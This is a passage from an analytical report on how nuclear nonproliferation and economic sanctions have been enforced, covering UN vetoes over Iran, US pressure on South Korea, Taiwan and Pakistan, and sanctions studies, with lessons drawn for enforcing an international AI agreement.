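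In September 2026 the committee still had no chair, and Russia's ambassador told the Council that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances" (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). A week later Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate. Eleven members had voted for the extension (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). A rule in force since 2022 required the General Assembly to debate the veto. It did so on 1 October, but it cannot override a veto (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

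Iran's compliance has worsened, although the snapback is only one possible cause. Iran had stopped cooperating with the IAEA after Israel and the US bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. It signed the September agreement to resume inspections, but ended it that November after another critical board resolution. A year later, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains unaccounted for. The IAEA is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

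Meanwhile the ordinary route moved slowly. The board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025, and its statute required it to report this to the Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the US, lists the meetings at which the board delayed the report to give Iran more time. The board voted to report on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding. Twenty-three states voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council met on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, given the Russian and Chinese vetoes.

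### What a multilateral body adds

Despite this record, the Security Council can legally bind states outside a treaty, which no hegemon or small bloc can do. North Korea left the NPT in 2003, and the Council has legally required it to give up its weapons since 2006. An American export ban applies only to American goods and companies Washington can reach, and a foreign government can call it a trade dispute.

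*Nuclear Collisions*, by Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues, stresses that international law depends on consent. It cites the legal scholar Michael Glennon's view that nobody can enforce a rule against a state that has not agreed to its enforcement. States accept the UN Security Council's binding decisions in advance when they join the UN, so Glennon's view is too strong for the Council. It is more accurate about whether those decisions can be carried out.

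A Council order also helps with second-order free riding, in which governments leave the punishing to others. Without an order, a government that keeps trading with a violator can say that it has no duty to stop, and its companies pick up the business that the punishing countries gave up. An order removes that excuse and spreads the cost of punishing over many more countries. Some governments will still cheat, but they have to hide it or, like Russia, openly dispute the order.

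A multilateral agency's findings can also be more believable than a rival state's. In 2003 the IAEA contradicted the United States about Iraq and was right. Thirteen other governments, including Argentina, Chile and Peru, co-sponsored the September 2026 resolution on Iran, which makes it harder to dismiss as an American complaint.

But many governments do not see the agency as neutral. Miller and colleagues report a widespread view among states without nuclear weapons that the great powers use the NPT to discipline others while exempting themselves and their friends. They quote a Brazilian expert who calls the regime a "politically driven tool in the hands of the United States". This suspicion makes governments slower to accept new inspection duties. An AI agency that relied heavily on American intelligence could face the same reaction.

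The NPT's most impressive achievement is its wide membership. Lee and Nacht (2020), in *Challenges to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, count only five states outside it and more than 130 that have accepted a protocol giving inspectors wider access. They consider the treaty largely effective, and credit a mixture of rewards, inspections and a shared norm against acquiring the bomb. If they are right, Iraq, North Korea and Iran make the treaty look less effective than it is, because the cases of states that comply never reach the Security Council. But Lee and Nacht also describe a "cartel" theory, in which the nuclear powers jointly bribed and coerced other states into giving up the bomb to protect their own position. Under that theory, the treaty works as long as the great powers want the same thing, as they roughly did in the Council over Iraq in 1991 and Iran until 2015.

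### What a voting rule can change

Better drafting could have prevented some of the failures, which were procedural. The IAEA board could have a deadline for reporting a violator. A deadline would matter more for an AI agreement than for a nuclear one, since a company could finish a forbidden training run in much less than fifteen months. A sanctions committee could decide by majority. The UN could employ its investigators permanently, so that nobody had to vote on keeping them. Liberia suggested something similar for Iran in June 2026, when it asked for interim reporting by the Secretariat, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

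Much depends on what happens when the Council can't agree, because a veto always favours that outcome.

| What the Council has to decide | Result if it adopts nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to impose new sanctions | No sanctions | Syria, 2011 |
| Whether to lift sanctions that have no end date | Sanctions stay | North Korea, since 2006 |
| Whether to renew a panel whose mandate is ending | Panel closes | North Korea, 2024 |
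| Whether to keep sanctions lifted after a snapback notice | Sanctions return | Iran, 2025 |

A treaty's drafters can therefore give the veto to the states that want punishment, but they can't make other states carry out the punishment. In 2025 the snapback produced the legal result its designers wanted, but Russia and China ignored it.

The deterrence formula from earlier can be adapted to show how much this matters. Suppose again that cheating brings a gain of 10, that others detect it with probability 0.8, and that the full penalty would cost the cheat 20. Let *q* be the chance that the Council decides to punish, and let *s* be the share of the penalty that states actually carry out. The threat deters when

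*0.8 × q × s × 20 > 10*

so *q × s* must exceed 0.625. An ideal voting rule could make the decision certain, with *q* equal to 1. But if states responsible for 40% of the penalty refused to apply it, *s* would be 0.6, the expected loss would be 9.6, and cheating would still pay. In practice the loss might be smaller still, because the states that refused could also sell the cheat what the others withheld.

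Baruch's rule would have changed the outcome of several of the votes above. Without a veto, the thirteen votes for the North Korea panel and the eleven for the Iran panel would have been enough to save both, and their reports would have been useful. But Russia would still have wanted North Korean shells. The UN Charter requires a permanent member to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party, but allows it to vote on sanctions, even against itself. The great powers insisted on this right in 1945 as a condition of joining.

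The US and China would probably insist on a veto again for AI. If they accepted a snapback instead, either could restore penalties against the other without the other's vote. But China would not sanction itself, and its trading partners might side with it, so the penalties on China would be those the US and its allies could impose anyway, with a stronger legal basis and perhaps a few more countries taking part.

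## How far has great-power pressure stopped nuclear spread?

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Security Council first ordered a state to disarm in 1991, so it deserves little credit for limiting the spread before then. By that time the United States had pressed several countries, most of them friendly states that relied on it for protection, into giving up work towards a bomb. Many other countries could have built one but never tried, and scholars disagree about how often American pressure was the reason.

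### How sanctions can succeed unseen

The main statistical case for American pressure is *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller. It compares how much countries around the world depended on the United States from 1950 to 2000 with whether they pursued nuclear weapons. Dependence means trade with the US, American economic and military aid, and American troops in the country, according to a 2019 roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues on Miller's later book.

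Until the mid-1970s, a friendly government could hope that the US would overlook its nuclear programme. India's nuclear test in 1974 alarmed Congress, which passed laws in 1976 and 1977 to cut off aid to countries that traded in the most sensitive nuclear technology. If the threat of sanctions matters, dependence on the US should have done more to keep states from seeking nuclear weapons after those laws than before.

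Such a threat can work and still look like a failure. Suppose a bomb is worth 10 to any state that wants one, while punishment would set a dependent state back by 20 but a self-reliant state by only 5.

| State | Loss if punished | Expected loss when the chance of punishment is 0.3 | Expected loss when the chance is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 20 | 6, so it starts a programme | 16, so it does not |
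| Self-reliant | 5 | 1.5, so it starts | 4, so it still starts |

Once punishment becomes likely, only self-reliant states start nuclear programmes. US sanctions against them then fail every time, even though the threat of sanctions has stopped all the dependent states from starting. Researchers call this a selection effect. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the roundtable's reviewers, compares it to speeding fines. Judging whether fines work means looking at the drivers who keep to the limit as well as at the tickets.

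The example also implies an exception, which is that a dependent state that started its programme when punishment seemed unlikely should give in once the threat becomes serious.

Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concluded that the deterrent effect of sanctions accounts for most of that decline. He found that from the late 1970s, states that depended heavily on the US became less likely to start a programme. But sanctions stopped programmes already under way in only 3 of 22 cases.

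That may be an overstatement, because other things changed in the same decade. The NPT came into force in 1970, and a few years later the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict what they sold. The pattern holds when Miller controls for whether each country had joined the NPT. But Fuhrmann points out that the treaty may also have changed the behaviour of countries outside it, which would appear in the statistics as an effect of American law.

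Dependence on the United States also brings protection, and a country with American troops on its soil has less need of a bomb, whatever Washington threatens. But this was as true in 1965 as in 1985, so protection can't easily explain why dependence mattered more after the laws changed. The evidence that American pressure deterred countries is fairly good, but the size of the effect is much less certain because there are only a dozen or so programmes to estimate it from.

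### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1971 President Richard Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops from South Korea. Its president, Park Chung Hee, started a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while the purchase was going ahead.

The US threatened to withhold loans for South Korea's next power reactor if it bought a French plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. In December 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked officials in Seoul whether they would risk the whole partnership with the United States for the plant. South Korea cancelled the purchase the following month.

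Miller counts South Korea as a state that started a nuclear weapons program before it expected sanctions and gave in once it expected them. The dates fit only loosely, because South Korea cancelled the plant about five months before the first of the new sanctions laws passed. Diplomats and lenders had already made the threat of sanctions believable.

Lanoszka (2018) is more sceptical, finding in *Atomic Assurance* that American coercion did less to prevent proliferation among allies than analysts have assumed. He also finds that it is easier to keep an ally from starting a nuclear weapons programme than to stop it later. The most effective leverage over an ally that had started was its economic or technological reliance on the US. South Korea, for example, needed American reactors and credit, which Washington could withhold without leaving the country open to invasion. A threat to abandon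 an ally altogether is less credible because the US would suffer too.

Taiwan was harder to stop permanently. It became interested in the bomb after China's first test in 1964 and bought a Canadian research reactor similar to the one that supplied India's plutonium. In 1973, American officials talked Taiwan out of buying a reprocessing plant. In 1976, after signs of secret work, its premier promised that Taiwan would not reprocess. About ten years later, Taiwan's scientists began building another facility for separating plutonium.

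Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear institute and a CIA informant, told the US that Taiwan was again pursuing nuclear weapons. He fled to America in January 1988, and Washington then made Taiwan shut the reactor down. Taiwan had tried again even though few governments have depended more on the US and the laws in force should have deterred it. It probably hoped to avoid detection, and might have done so for longer without such a senior informant.

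### Pakistan

Pakistan began its programme in 1972, after losing a war to India. The US cut off aid in 1977 over Pakistan's plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. France abandoned the sale in 1978 under American pressure, but Pakistan was also working on uranium enrichment, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. The US cut off aid again in April 1979, but Pakistan was receiving little by then.

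In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the US needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. The US defence secretary, Harold Brown, said Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being" (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). In 1981 the Reagan administration offered Pakistan a $3.2 billion aid package.

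Pakistan now depended on the US far more than in 1977, so losing American aid would have hurt much more. But it had little reason to expect that while the Soviet war in Afghanistan lasted. From 1985, a law made aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this until 1989, despite growing evidence to the contrary from US intelligence agencies. The Soviet army left Afghanistan that year, and in 1990 Bush stopped certifying and the aid ended. Pakistan tested its bombs in 1998.

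Miller had argued that inducements work less well than sanctions. The political scientist Andrew Coe, another of the roundtable's reviewers, replies that American offers failed with Pakistan because it expected the aid whether or not it stopped its nuclear programme. He concludes that rewards, like penalties, have to depend on how a country behaves, and in the 1980s neither did.

### The Soviet contribution

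Washington could not have stopped most countries from getting nuclear weapons if Moscow had been arming its own allies with them. The US opposed every new nuclear state and thought it would fail if it made exceptions for allies. Coe's explanation is that the Soviet Union would have made exceptions too. Each time Washington let an ally have the bomb, Moscow could have let one of its own allies have it. Neither superpower would have gained much on the other, and both would have lost influence over their newly armed allies.

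Coe and Vaynman (2015) built a game-theoretic model of this in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. It combines the cartel theory mentioned earlier with the view that the NPT is a grand bargain, in which countries give up the bomb in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and the assurance that their neighbours will do the same. In the model, the cartel and the bargain depend on each other, because most countries comply willingly only if they expect the superpowers to stop the rest, and the superpowers can stop the rest only if there are few of them.

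Suppose that the superpowers together can coerce at most ten of 100 countries. If 95 comply willingly, the superpowers can coerce the other five. If only 85 do, the superpowers cannot stop five of the remaining 15 from going nuclear, and neighbours of those five may then stop complying too. Enforcement can therefore collapse suddenly even when the enforcers are no weaker than before.

Coe and Vaynman found support for the theory after testing it against the treaty's negotiating history and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Coe also reports that from the mid-1960s the US opposed nuclear weapons for every state that lacked them, including some it only suspected of being interested in them.

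The United States and the Soviet Union colluded several times to limit nuclear spread. In August 1967 their delegations presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1977 Moscow told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and joint pressure stopped it. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union had made this a condition of supplying reactors. But South Africa still built six bombs, and North Korea eventually left the treaty.

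Historians are less sure about the motives. Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the superpowers' unhappy experience with their own nuclear-armed allies, France and China. Leopoldo Nuti, in the same forum as Maddux and Macdonald, thinks Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany, and to the rough equality in nuclear strength that made both superpowers want a stable Europe. He adds that both superpowers put larger strategic aims ahead of nonproliferation when the two conflicted. Pakistan is a clear example, although it does not refute a theory about what the superpowers did in most cases.

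This disagreement affects how likely the US and China are to form such a bloc to enforce an AI agreement. If trouble with allies was enough to bring the superpowers together, the US and China might cooperate as soon as smaller states began building dangerous systems. If it took rough equality and shared vulnerability, a government that still expected to win the AI race would have little reason to join. Either way, the nuclear bloc did not restrain its own members. The Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled between 1968, when the NPT opened for signature, and the mid-1980s.

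### What the treaty added to the pressure

Persuading a country to join the treaty was often easier than coercing it later, and the United States did most of the persuading. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that countries closely tied to the American-led order usually joined nonproliferation agreements after ordinary diplomacy, while others needed high-level attention, rewards or threats. A 2024 roundtable on the book by Amadae, Miller and colleagues summarises its warning that the regime could collapse if American dominance declined.

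Gibbons's cases show how long states took to join the NPT. Japan, a close American ally, signed in 1970 but ratified only in 1976. Egypt did not ratify until 1981, and it still refuses the stricter inspection protocol while Israel stays outside the treaty. Cuba, under an American embargo, did not join until 2002. This order fits Gibbons's argument, though Egypt and Cuba also had their own security reasons to wait.

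Many states were slow to comply after joining the NPT, which gives members 18 months to bring an inspection agreement into force. Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* puts the average delay at nearly ten years. Only 55% of members had a full agreement in force in 1995, rising to 87% by 2010. Many of the latecomers had no nuclear facilities to inspect, so nobody thought they were worth punishing.

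An institution's record of compliance may still affect how states behave. Kaplow (2014) argues that when states comply because others do, past violations make future ones more likely, even if the rules stay the same. Data on violations of the nuclear regime strongly supported this. A treaty whose members are seen to keep it therefore needs less outside pressure, at least for a while, than one that begins with several open breaches. The enforcer also has a reason to keep some breaches quiet, since known breaches can encourage more.

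### Violations that the enforcer overlooks

When the US discovered Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1960, it pressed for inspections. American scientists visited about once a year until 1969 but never found the underground plant where Israel separated plutonium. In July 1969 Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, advised that the minimum aim might be to "keep Israeli possession from becoming an established international fact".

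That September, Nixon and Israeli prime minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding. The US stopped pressing Israel to disarm or join the NPT, and Israel did not test or declare its weapons. Israel had broken no treaty, since it had never joined the NPT. But over the next decade it became the largest recipient of American aid, and the US never used that aid to make it give up the bomb. Miller's measure of dependence shows how much the US can take away from a country, but not whether any president would be willing to take it away.

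After failing to stop South Africa and Pakistan from acquiring nuclear weapons, American officials also asked them to keep the weapons hidden. Maddux and Macdonald describe this as a stronger effort against proliferation than many people realised, but still as gentler treatment for useful partners. Hidden arsenals were probably less dangerous than tested ones, because neighbours had less reason to respond.

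Declassified American documents suggest that US leaders generally told other governments about a violation when they thought they could reverse it. They kept it quiet when they thought it irreversible and expected the news to lead others to violate the rule too. A neighbour might feel threatened and want a bomb for self-defence, or a government might conclude that the rule was weaker, and breaking it less disgraceful, than it had thought.

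Suppose an enforcer watches two states. It gets 1 point for each state that ends up complying and loses 0.2 points for hiding a violation. It discovers that one state has cheated.

| What the enforcer expects | Points if it exposes the cheat | Points if it hides the violation |
|---|---|---|
| The cheat will stop, and the other state will comply | 2 | 0.8 |
| The cheat will not stop, but the other will comply anyway | 1 | 0.8 |
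| The cheat will not stop, and the other will copy it if it finds out | 0 | 0.8 |

Hiding the violation is worthwhile only in the last row. But other states can work this out too, and may begin to suspect undisclosed violations. An international inspectorate with a duty to report would help, because it has less freedom to choose what to reveal. If the US were the main source of intelligence on secret AI projects, other governments would have to wonder what it was leaving out.

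Kaplow's paper on selective enforcement finds another reason for leniency. It scores each state by the nonproliferation agreements it has joined, much as researchers place legislators on a political scale by their votes. Among states that pursued nuclear weapons, those with better scores were less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities. Kaplow suggests that other governments expected these states to respond to milder pressure and thought them less dangerous if they did not.

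This conflicts with the legal idea that breaking a promise is worse than never making one. It may partly reflect friendship, since the countries that join most agreements are often American partners. Either way, a government planning to cheat on an AI agreement could have a reason to sign every related declaration first.

### Bombing as a last resort

Force has delayed nuclear programmes, but its longer-term effect varies. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a much larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered ten years later. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Iraq had more money and more trained scientists than Syria, and Syria was soon in a civil war.

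Iran's programme was bigger and more widely scattered than either. Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025, two days before Iran and the US were due to resume nuclear talks. On 22 June the US dropped fourteen 13-tonne bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and fired missiles at Isfahan. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the war began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

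The attacks did heavy damage. In November 2025 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran was not enriching uranium anywhere because its plants had been attacked. But people disagree about how long the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear programme. President Trump said that the sites had been "obliterated". An early American military intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought that Iran could be running some centrifuges again within months.

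Some of these estimates measured different things. Rebuilding a large industrial plant takes years, but a state that already has uranium enriched to 60% needs only a small plant to finish enriching it, because most of the work is done. The delay therefore depends heavily on whether Iran can recover its stock and whether it has centrifuges hidden elsewhere, and overhead images of bomb damage can't show either.

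The US and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the June 2025 ceasefire. Nuclear sites were only part of a campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets in its first day. The decision to fight again suggests that the US and Israeli governments did not think the first war had solved the problem. The effect of the second war on the nuclear programme remains unclear because inspectors still cannot visit the bombed sites.

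In the deterrence formula, the attacks raised the penalty for pursuing a bomb, but they also ended Iran's cooperation with inspectors, which lowered the chance of detecting the next attempt. Iran may now be further from a bomb than in May 2025, but outsiders know less about how far. There is also disagreement over whether Iran's leaders want a bomb more than they did before the attacks. The bombing may have convinced them that another attempt would be too dangerous, or that only a weapon would prevent a third attack.

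Bombing a data centre would raise a similar problem if the government had already copied a finished model elsewhere. The copy would be much easier to hide than several hundred kilograms of uranium.

### Is American pressure getting weaker?

In *The End of Inhibition*, Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that US nonproliferation policy is losing its effect because American power, political agreement at home and legitimacy abroad have all declined. American power relative to other great powers matters as well as its power relative to the target, because a strong patron can replace what the United States takes away.

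By one index of military potential, the US share of world power was above 20% in the 1960s, 15% in 1989 and 13% in 2016. China's share rose from 11% in 1989 to 23% in 2016. The index exaggerates the change because it counts things such as population and steel production, but shares of world output, adjusted for prices, also shifted toward China. Between 1990 and 2021, the US share fell from 20% to 16% and China's rose from 3.2% to 19%.

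The nuclear industry has changed even more. The US has supplied only 4 of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while Russia and China have supplied 19. In 2014 the US wanted Vietnam to make a binding promise not to enrich uranium, but Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions, and the US settled for a non-binding statement. In 1976 the US stopped South Korea's plutonium plant partly by threatening to cut off the supply of American reactors, a threat that would now deter few buyers.

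The US has also had to do more to reassure South Korea. In April 2023 South Korea reaffirmed its existing promise not to build a bomb, and in return it got closer consultation on American nuclear planning and more visible deployments of American forces near the peninsula. Anderson and colleagues describe this as the US giving more for the same result. This was partly because of North Korea's new ability to strike American cities, which would have worried South Korea even if the US had lost no power elsewhere.

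Iran has found other customers for its oil. By 2022 it was selling more to China than in 2017, when it was free of the main American sanctions. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the more serious loss is the help of Russia and China. Both countries now shield Iran and North Korea, as the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) also reports. The United States could sustain its pressure when the other superpower was not working against it.

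The US has weakened some of its own threats. Nicholas Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that sanctions deter only if a state can expect to escape them by behaving well. Iraq remained under sanctions after it had dismantled its weapons programmes, and the US invaded it in 2003. Libya gave up its programme the same year, and eight years later the US backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. In 2018 Trump withdrew the US from the Iran nuclear deal and restored sanctions while Iran was still complying.

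The earlier formula can show the damage. Let *r* be the chance that the enforcer punishes a state even if it complies. A threat now deters only when cheating adds enough to the expected penalty:

*(d × q − r) × P > G*

Suppose a state would gain 10 (*G*) by cheating and lose 20 (*P*) if punished, with a 0.8 chance of detection (*d*) and a 0.9 chance that detection leads to action (*q*). If the state expects no punishment when it complies, cheating adds 14.4 to its expected loss, which exceeds the gain, so the threat works. If it still sees a 0.3 chance of punishment when it complies, cheating adds only 8.4 and the threat fails. Making action certain after detection would raise that figure to 10, which only equals the gain. Heavier penalties would help less than they seem to, because a complying state would risk them too.

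Miller has since argued against the gloomiest forecasts in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (2024). Miller accepts that there are many reasons to think the risk is growing, but notes that governments have managed several of them before without widespread proliferation. The concessions Washington has to make and the sanctions its targets can survive suggest that American pressure is weakening, but the number of countries with the bomb has not yet grown as a result. The last country to join them was North Korea, which held its first test in 2006.

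## Do penalties work better from one state or from a group?

Researchers have tried to answer this question by studying hundreds of past sanctions and counting how many succeeded. Few of these sanctions were meant to enforce a treaty, and most were aimed at changing some other government policy, so they are only indirect evidence about enforcing an AI agreement.

### How often sanctions succeed

The economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues built the first large collection of sanctions episodes. *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* (Hufbauer 2014) reports that about a third of 224 episodes since 1914 succeeded. An episode counts as a success if the country imposing sanctions got at least part of what it wanted and the sanctions contributed substantially to that result.

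The American episodes allow a rough comparison, because subtracting those in which the US acted alone from the total leaves those in which it had partners.

| Period | Successes when the US acted alone | Successes when it had partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–1969 | 10 of 19 (53%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| 1970–2014 | 11 of 54 (20%) | 25 of 57 (44%) |

Before 1970, American sanctions succeeded slightly more often without partners. Since then, they have succeeded more than twice as often with partners as without. The decline of American economic dominance may explain the change, but other countries may also have joined mainly when they expected the sanctions to succeed. Hufbauer is wary of large coalitions because members weaken the sanctions to reach agreement. He recommends imposing harsh sanctions at once, which a government can rarely do while it is still recruiting partners.

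The political scientist Robert Pape thought the overall success rate was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes that Hufbauer's team had then claimed among 115 cases, and accepted only five. Force had decided 18 of the others, and in eight the target had not made the concession demanded. Six, mostly trade disputes, did not meet Pape's definition of sanctions, and three were unclear. The supposed successes included the League of Nations' pressure on Greece in 1925, although the League had rejected economic sanctions and sent warships, and American pressure on Taiwan in 1976, after which Taiwan went on reprocessing nuclear fuel.

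Some of Pape's objections are hard to answer, but he rechecked only the claimed successes, not the claimed failures, so his recount could only lower the success rate. Some of his new verdicts are also debatable. For example, he attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, while many historians give more weight to America's refusal to support the pound.

David Baldwin, another political scientist, suggested that the two sides in this debate may be talking about different things. He argued that sanctions partly succeed whenever they hurt a target that refuses to comply. Pape replied that by that standard sanctions could never fail. Both measures matter for an AI agreement. Pape's is the right one for judging whether a violator will stop, but a penalty that fails to stop one violator may still deter the next.

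### Why coalitions come apart

Sanctions usually do more economic damage when more states join them. The economists Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier estimated in 2015 that multilateral sanctions cut a target's annual growth in GDP per person by more than two percentage points, and American sanctions alone by at most one. But Kaempfer and Lowenberg noted in *Unilateral Versus Multilateral International Sanctions* (1999) that multilateral sanctions often achieve less politically than unilateral ones.

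*Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) offered an explanation based on 110 observations from Hufbauer's data. It found that results depended on whether an international organisation had called for or approved the sanctions. In Drezner's statistical model, each feature of a case raises or lowers a score that predicts how much the target will concede. The published estimates imply the following scores, where a state acting alone without an organisation's backing scores zero.

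| Cooperation from other states | Without an organisation | With an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | −0.59 | −0.16 |
| Modest | −1.19 | +0.16 |
| Significant | −1.78 | +0.48 |

Sanctions by an ad hoc coalition, formed for one dispute, work less well than sanctions by a lone state, and the gap widens as cooperation increases. This comparison is between sanctions that do equal economic damage. A broad coalition does more damage, but that offsets only about a quarter of the gap. Drezner concludes that organised coalitions, those backed by an organisation, are significantly more effective than lone states, but the estimates support this only for fairly broad coalitions, and even then the advantage is small. The estimates also rest on just 24 episodes in which an organisation gave its support.

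Drezner attributes the failure of coalitions to governments deserting them, which the target expects and waits for. He settled on this explanation after finding no support for two others. He saw no sign that coalitions fail because they form over the hardest disputes. Smuggling did not explain the failures either, since targets of larger coalitions still suffered more.

The American grain embargo against the Soviet Union, imposed after the invasion of Afghanistan, shows how quickly one country after another can abandon a joint penalty. President Carter announced the embargo in January 1980, and eight days later the other main exporters promised not to take advantage of it. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina pulled out. Australia and then Canada increased their sales too. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year,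 and President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981.

An international organisation can make members less likely to abandon sanctions by compensating those that lose trade, as happened to Jordan and Turkey when they sanctioned Iraq. Regular meetings reassure each government that the others are still applying the sanctions. The organisation's approval also helps leaders resist pressure at home. During the 1993–94 dispute over North Korea's nuclear programme, Japan was reluctant to impose sanctions without UN backing, partly because some of its political parties had embarrassing financial links to a pro-North Korean association.

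### Why the larger dataset gives a different answer

Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, used a newer dataset and came to the opposite conclusion about groups in general, finding that multilateral sanctions work more often than unilateral ones. An expanded version of that dataset, described by Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, has 1,412 cases. Among those with a known outcome, the target gave in at least partly in 170 of 335 multilateral cases (51%) and 214 of 689 unilateral ones (31%).

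The two datasets contain different kinds of cases. In 40% of the newer one's cases, a government threatened sanctions but never imposed them. A study of only imposed sanctions would miss the threats that worked. Almost half of the newer dataset's cases are purely trade disputes, which Hufbauer's team meant to exclude and Pape thought irrelevant to political coercion. A government that settles a tariff dispute may still refuse to give up a weapon or an AI project.

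The results also depend on how success is defined. Morgan and colleagues get an overall success rate of 27% if the target must give in and every unknown outcome counts as a failure. It rises to 56% if negotiated settlements count and unknown outcomes are left out. A settlement may include concessions by the country that imposed the sanctions, so some of these successes are compromises. In the Global Sanctions Data Base, another large collection, about half of the stated goals were at least partly achieved and about 35% completely, according to The New York Times (2022).

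Even the distinction between one state and a group is unclear. Morgan and colleagues treat the EU as a single sender when its members adopt a common policy, so some well-organised groups may count as one actor. Drezner's measure of cooperation can also mislead, because it records what governments promised at the start. The grain embargo scores fairly high, although most of the cooperation soon disappeared.

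The studies agree more about organisations. Bapat and Morgan found that whether states do better acting alone or together depends on the number of issues in dispute and on whether an international institution is involved. When there are several issues, the target can offer one coalition member what it wants most and leave the other members' issues unresolved. A coalition would find it easier to sustain a demand to shut down one forbidden training run than a package that also covered trade, human rights and Taiwan.

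*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested 18 possible causes of success in every combination, using 262,143 statistical models. Only an institution's involvement and high costs to the target were reliably linked to success for both threats and imposed sanctions, although institutions may choose to back the stronger cases. Having more than one sender had no systematic effect, which is the best evidence that adding senders does little by itself.

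### States that profit from breaking sanctions

When one country stops selling to a target, companies elsewhere can charge the target more. Bryan Early, a political scientist, studied nearly a hundred cases of American sanctions from 1950 to 2002. He looked for third countries whose trade with the target rose sharply after the sanctions began. Having one such country in a given year made the sanctions 30% less likely to succeed that year.

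America's closest military allies were far more likely than other countries to become sanctions-busters. Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Spain all traded with Cuba, and for decades the United Arab Emirates helped Iran to get around American sanctions. An ally is probably willing to take the business because it expects Washington to forgive it.

Early and Robert Spice also compared organisations in 164 sanctions episodes. The EU and the Arab League were much better at keeping their own members from breaking sanctions than larger organisations such as the UN, even though EU members were otherwise especially likely to break them. A small organisation can monitor its members and reach agreement more easily, but it can do little about traders outside it. The UN formally covers those traders but has weaker control over each of them.

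Newer trade data confirm that members of the same coalition can behave very differently. Syropoulos, Felbermayr and colleagues (2022), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, estimate that the partial sanctions imposed on Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014 cut its trade with the sanctioning countries by 21% on average. Canada's trade with Russia fell clearly, but America's showed no statistically clear fall, and the estimated effects for Japan and Portugal were positive. Complete trade bans, which are rarer, cut trade by about 73%. Since 1990, group bans have reduced each member's trade with the target less than bans by single states have, but groups still do more total damage because more countries take part.

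After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, goods also took new routes. The economists Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply, especially for goods that Western countries no longer sold directly to Russia. The exporting countries belonged to the coalition, so some of the leakage began with the coalition's own companies.

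### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

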